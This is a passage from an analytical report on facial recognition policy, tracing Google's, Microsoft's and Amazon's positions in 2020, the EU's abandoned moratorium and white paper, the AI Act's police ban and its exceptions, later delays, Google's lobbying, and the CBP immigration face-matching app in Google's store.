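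Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the ACLU, welcomed the companies' decisions, "as little and as late as it may be". He also told Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that would, in his view, legitimise and expand police use. The ACLU had criticised one such bill in California. A law could therefore meet Microsoft's condition and still allow much of what the ACLU wanted to stop.

### Did a pause cost Google anything?

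Sceptics attributed the difference between Pichai's and Smith's positions in January 2020 to the fact that a ban would hurt Microsoft's sales and not Google's. The San Francisco Chronicle's editorial board wrote that Google "might be just fine" with a five-year ban, because its rivals sold facial recognition and it did not, in a piece republished by Government Technology as *Why Does Google Want Government to Regulate AI?*. The Next Web's *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (2020) went further and accused Pichai of wanting governments to regulate his competitors' AI but not his own. Its writer still agreed with him about facial recognition, but thought a complete ban on government use would make more sense.

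Google's position, however, meant staying out of a growing market. Johnson wrote in VentureBeat that investors had put more than $70 billion into AI companies in 2019, and that facial recognition ranked high among the areas they funded. Smith, whose company sold the technology, had warned that without regulation, companies would have to choose between acting responsibly and gaining market share.

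Google had accepted this cost in 2018, more than a year before the Commission's draft leaked, so it can't have held back to profit from a European ban. By January 2020, though, a pause would have cost Google little more and would have stopped its rivals from selling facial recognition for use in public places while it stayed out of the market. The 2018 decision is therefore better evidence of Google's caution than Pichai's remark in Brussels. Smith's opposition should also be given less weight, since he was defending a product that Microsoft sold.

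The companies' positions in January 2020 were roughly these:

| | Product sold | Police customers | Law wanted | View of a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Celebrity Recognition, but no general-purpose API | None for a general-purpose API | Proportionate rules that build on existing law | Pichai open to a "waiting period" |
| **Microsoft** | General-purpose API | No US police departments, by Smith's account in June 2020 | Independent testing, notices, human review, court orders for tracking | Opposed |
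| **Amazon** | Rekognition, a general-purpose API | Yes | Some rules, with changes to Washington's testing requirement | Still selling to police; "skepticism" about restrictions in 2019, according to Carlyle |

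## What became of the proposed ban and of Google's restraint?

The Commission had dropped the temporary ban by late January 2020. The EU later enacted a permanent ban, but it applies only to police identifying people in real time. In 2022, Google was still telling the White House about its 2018 sales decision. In 2025, the company removed the surveillance clause from its AI Principles, and its app store distributed a face-matching app made for US immigration enforcement.

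### The draft of 21 January

The next known version of the white paper is dated 21 January 2020, the day after Pichai spoke. Officials had removed the moratorium and the specific obligations for public authorities, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission abandons idea of a moratorium on facial recognition*. Instead, anyone carrying out mass surveillance would need "clear criteria" for identifying individuals, and some systems would have to meet accuracy standards.

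There is no evidence that Pichai's visit influenced the change, though the timing might suggest it. The press had just reported that he supported the ban, so officials who wanted to please him would have had a reason to keep it. The drafters had also argued against the ban in December. According to The Irish Times' *EU backs away from call for blanket ban on facial recognition tech*, one person familiar with their draft told the Financial Times that the Commission's departments had never seriously discussed the idea. Another said that civil rights campaigners liked a full ban but "the security community" opposed it because its members thought facial recognition was a good tool.

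News that the EU had dropped the idea of a ban came out at the end of the month. Reuters' *European Union drops idea of facial recognition ban in public areas* (2020) said that Pichai had "voiced support" for a ban, without mentioning his "maybe".

### What the white paper offered instead

The European Commission's final white paper, published on 19 February, proposed new legal requirements only for high-risk AI. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it was used in a risky sector, such as healthcare or transport, and the particular use was itself likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment system would meet the first condition but not the second.

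Remote biometric identification, the EU's term for identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, would count as high-risk in every sector. Suppliers and users would therefore face rules on training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The Commission's definition covered systems that continuously identify many people in a public space by checking them against a database, but not face unlock on a phone.

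The paper also had a heading for requirements specific to this technology, but there the Commission restated existing law and added no new requirements. The GDPR forbids using biometric data to identify people, with a few exceptions, mainly for a "substantial public interest" recognised in law. A separate directive covers the police and allows such identification only where strictly necessary. The Commission then promised a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote identification in public places.

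Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of the plans, told reporters a few days before the paper came out that its message was "let's pause and figure out if there are any" circumstances in which to authorise the technology. According to Saudi Gazette's *Fear of Big Brother guides EU rules on AI* (2020), an AFP report, she explained her reasoning by comparing facial recognition to security cameras in city centres, where someone puts up one camera, finds a blind angle and adds another, until there are cameras everywhere. AFP noted that a ban or moratorium would have needed the backing of the member states, whereas the Commission could recommend caution by itself.

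Her pause had no legal force. The white paper did not require any police force or company to wait while the debate went on.

Vestager also argued that existing law already did much of what a ban would do. The Next Web's *Automated facial recognition breaches GDPR, says EU digital chief* (2020) reported that she said the GDPR "would say 'don't use it'" because an operator cannot get consent from everyone who walks past. Her claim was too strong, because consent is only one of the possible legal grounds, and her own white paper named public interest as the main one. The GDPR also does not apply to police use, which worried campaigners most.

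Rights groups made that objection at once. Writing for the campaign group Liberties in *EU Commission Embraces Remote Facial Recognition?*, Reich predicted that police across Europe would use the technology "in ways they see fit", often under doubtful readings of national law. According to Statewatch, Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, a network of such groups, said the EU had to prevent the deployment of mass surveillance technology until it fully understood the effects on people. This was the original argument for a moratorium, though the network wanted more than the December draft had offered. Access Now, one of its members, called the processing of biometric data in publicly accessible places a "red line" and wanted it banned outright.

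IAPP reported that 28 per cent of respondents to the public consultation on the white paper supported a ban, and that Kilian Gross, a Commission official, said his colleagues would "not exclude any option".

### The ban the EU enacted

The Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. That October, the European Parliament called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition, according to EUobserver's *MEPs back EU facial-recognition ban for police*. In June 2023, Parliament adopted a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance as its negotiating position, but a three-day negotiation that December ended in a ban with exceptions for the police, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

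The ban is in Article 5 of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces from the EU's Official Journal. It forbids the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, and has applied since 2 February 2025. Police may still use the technology where it is strictly necessary:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
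- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find or identify a suspect in one of the crimes listed in the Act, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years

The first exception covers the benefit that both Pichai and Brad Smith had mentioned in Brussels, finding missing people.

The exceptions apply only in member states that have passed a law allowing them, and a state may allow fewer or none. The police must then assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without permission if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the court or authority refuses. Before the police can act against someone because of a match,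 two trained people must confirm it separately, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The same analysis identifies uses that the ban does not cover. Police can search recorded footage after a significant delay, because that is not "real-time". A shop can check its customers against a list of suspected thieves if it is acting for itself and not for the police. The Act treats both uses as high-risk and regulates them.

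The Act is stricter than the December draft in some respects and looser in others. The Act's ban has no end date, whereas the draft's would have ended after perhaps three to five years. The Act also covers features besides the face, such as a person's voice or way of walking. But the draft would have applied to companies as well as public bodies, and it had no exemption for searches of recordings.

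If the draft's ban had included a generous security exception, it might have mainly stopped shops and stadiums from using facial recognition. The EU instead banned police use and set lighter rules for private operators.

One other prohibition in Article 5 does apply to companies. It bars anyone from supplying or using an AI system that builds a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security camera footage. Clearview AI had built its database in roughly this way.

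Amnesty International's *Bloc's decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* quotes its adviser Mher Hakobyan as saying that the EU had in effect "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance". This overstates the law, since the Act forbids most live identification by police and allows the exceptions only under a further national law. His criticism is stronger on practical grounds, because police who want to use an exception must already have the cameras and software in place, and to find one person they must scan everyone who passes.

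Five years also passed between the white paper and the ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, data protection authorities took little action over police use of live facial recognition in that time, and their related cases all concerned private companies, chiefly Clearview. This may be because few police forces used the technology, or because the existing law on which the Commission had relied in 2020 was a weak check on them.

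### The delay for high-risk systems

The Act's rules for permitted uses are not yet in force. They cover biometric identification, among other things, and were due in August 2026, as Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain* explained when the Commission proposed to postpone them. The EU agreed to the delay in July 2026, and its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new start date as 2 December 2027. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states. They did not change the start date of the police ban.

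Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply. A private operator's system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it is on the market before December 2027, unless its design later changes significantly. A supermarket chain could therefore install live face matching in 2026 and never have to follow those rules. It would still have to satisfy the GDPR, which is a serious obstacle but already applied in January 2020.

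### What Google asked the EU for

Google filed its response to the white paper in May 2020 and summarised it in a blog post, *Responding to the European Commission's AI white paper*. The post opens with Pichai's January visit to Brussels. It does not mention facial recognition, a waiting period or a ban, although the Commission had just invited a debate on when to allow the technology in public.

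Google praised the Commission's "proportionate, risk-based approach" and asked for a more nuanced definition of high risk. It also had doubts about requiring a new assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. It wanted existing regulators to extend their reviews to AI, as a medical regulator might with diagnostic software. Where no existing rules clearly applied, it proposed that companies follow official guidance and assess their own systems, possibly with further scrutiny after launch.

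Applied to facial recognition, this would have been light regulation. No European regulator approves surveillance software the way regulators approve medical devices, so the supplier would probably have judged its own product. Google was writing about AI in general and may have wanted stricter rules for face matching, but it did not say so in the post. It did write that its principles ruled out AI "to support mass surveillance", which sounds firmer than the clause itself, which allowed surveillance that broke no accepted norms.

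In March 2021, a few weeks before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Google's lobbyists met Commission officials in private. Fanta obtained the minutes and reported on them for the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Google tells EU that users bear responsibility for discrimination*. The lobbyists said that the users of an AI system should make sure they understood it and should "bear the obligation not to discriminate". They also warned against overemphasising risks. Asked about software that reads emotions, for instance in job interviews, they called it "highly sensitive" and said it would need strong safeguards. Fanta does not report any discussion of identifying people by their faces.

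The lobbyists' position fits poorly with Google's decision to hold back its own API instead of relying on customers to use it responsibly. It is still defensible, because a police force knows whom it is searching for and the supplier does not. The Commission had written in the white paper that each duty should fall on whoever is best placed to deal with the risk. Google also told Fanta that companies had a clear responsibility not to build discriminatory technology.

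### The call for a pause in 2023

In March 2023, three years after his Brussels speech, Pichai faced a request for a different moratorium. An open letter, whose signatories included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose the pause.

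Pichai did not commit to pausing AI development when the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork asked why he couldn't just email his engineers and tell them to stop (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied. He said he saw no way to do it effectively "without getting governments involved", and that the idea needed much more thought. He repeated that AI was too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well.

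The letter's signatories wanted to halt the development of a whole class of models, regardless of their use. In 2020, the Commission's officials had considered stopping only the use of facial recognition in public places, while research continued. A pause would also have affected Google differently, because it was competing to build the most capable models in 2023, whereas in 2020 it had no general-purpose facial recognition service to suspend.

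His point about rivals is harder to reconcile with Google's own record. Google decided in 2018 not to sell facial recognition, even though Microsoft and Amazon were both selling it. However, a company can reduce its own part in surveillance by not selling the technology, even if others do, while a laboratory that stops training models as its competitors continue may do little to slow the development of AI.

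### Surveillance and the app store

In February 2025 Google removed the list of technologies it would not build or deploy from its AI Principles, including the clause on surveillance. Employees and campaigners could no longer hold the company to that clause, vague as it was. The change did not by itself reverse Google's decision on facial recognition, which the company had made product by product and never written into the principles.

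Later that year Google also became involved in government facial recognition through its app store. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) released Mobile Identify, an app for local police who help with immigration enforcement. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app shows whether to contact ICE or let the person go. It appeared in Google's Play store on 30 October, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP provides facial recognition mobile app for local law enforcement* (2025).

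Google had meanwhile been removing apps that people used to warn each other about nearby ICE agents. 404 Media's *Google Has Chosen a Side in Trump's Mass Deportation Effort* compared these removals with Google's decision on the CBP app and reported that Google regarded ICE agents as a vulnerable group. A representative of Red Dot, one of the removed apps, saw "100% dissonance" in the company's position. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google accused of enabling immigrant surveillance and censorship of ICE tracking apps* reprinted Google's reply that the CBP app was "only usable with an official government login" and did not publicly broadcast users' data or location.

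The reply explains that Google treated the apps differently because Red Dot, unlike Mobile Identify, showed the public where agents were. It does not address the people whose faces officers scan, who have no login and may have no choice about being scanned.

Hosting the app did not break the 2018 commitment. Kent Walker had said only that Google Cloud would not sell a general-purpose API, and nothing in these reports suggests that Google supplied the face matching. Google was distributing another organisation's software, as it does for millions of developers. But in 2013 it had used its control over distribution to keep facial recognition off Glass by refusing to approve such apps.

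Mobile Identify later disappeared from the store. Google said it had not removed the app and referred questions to the developer, as reported in 404 Media's *DHS's Immigrant-Hunting App Removed from Google Play Store*. CBP would not say whether officers were still using it, according to Biometric Update's *CBP Mobile Identify app pulled from Google Play Store amid intensifying scrutiny*.
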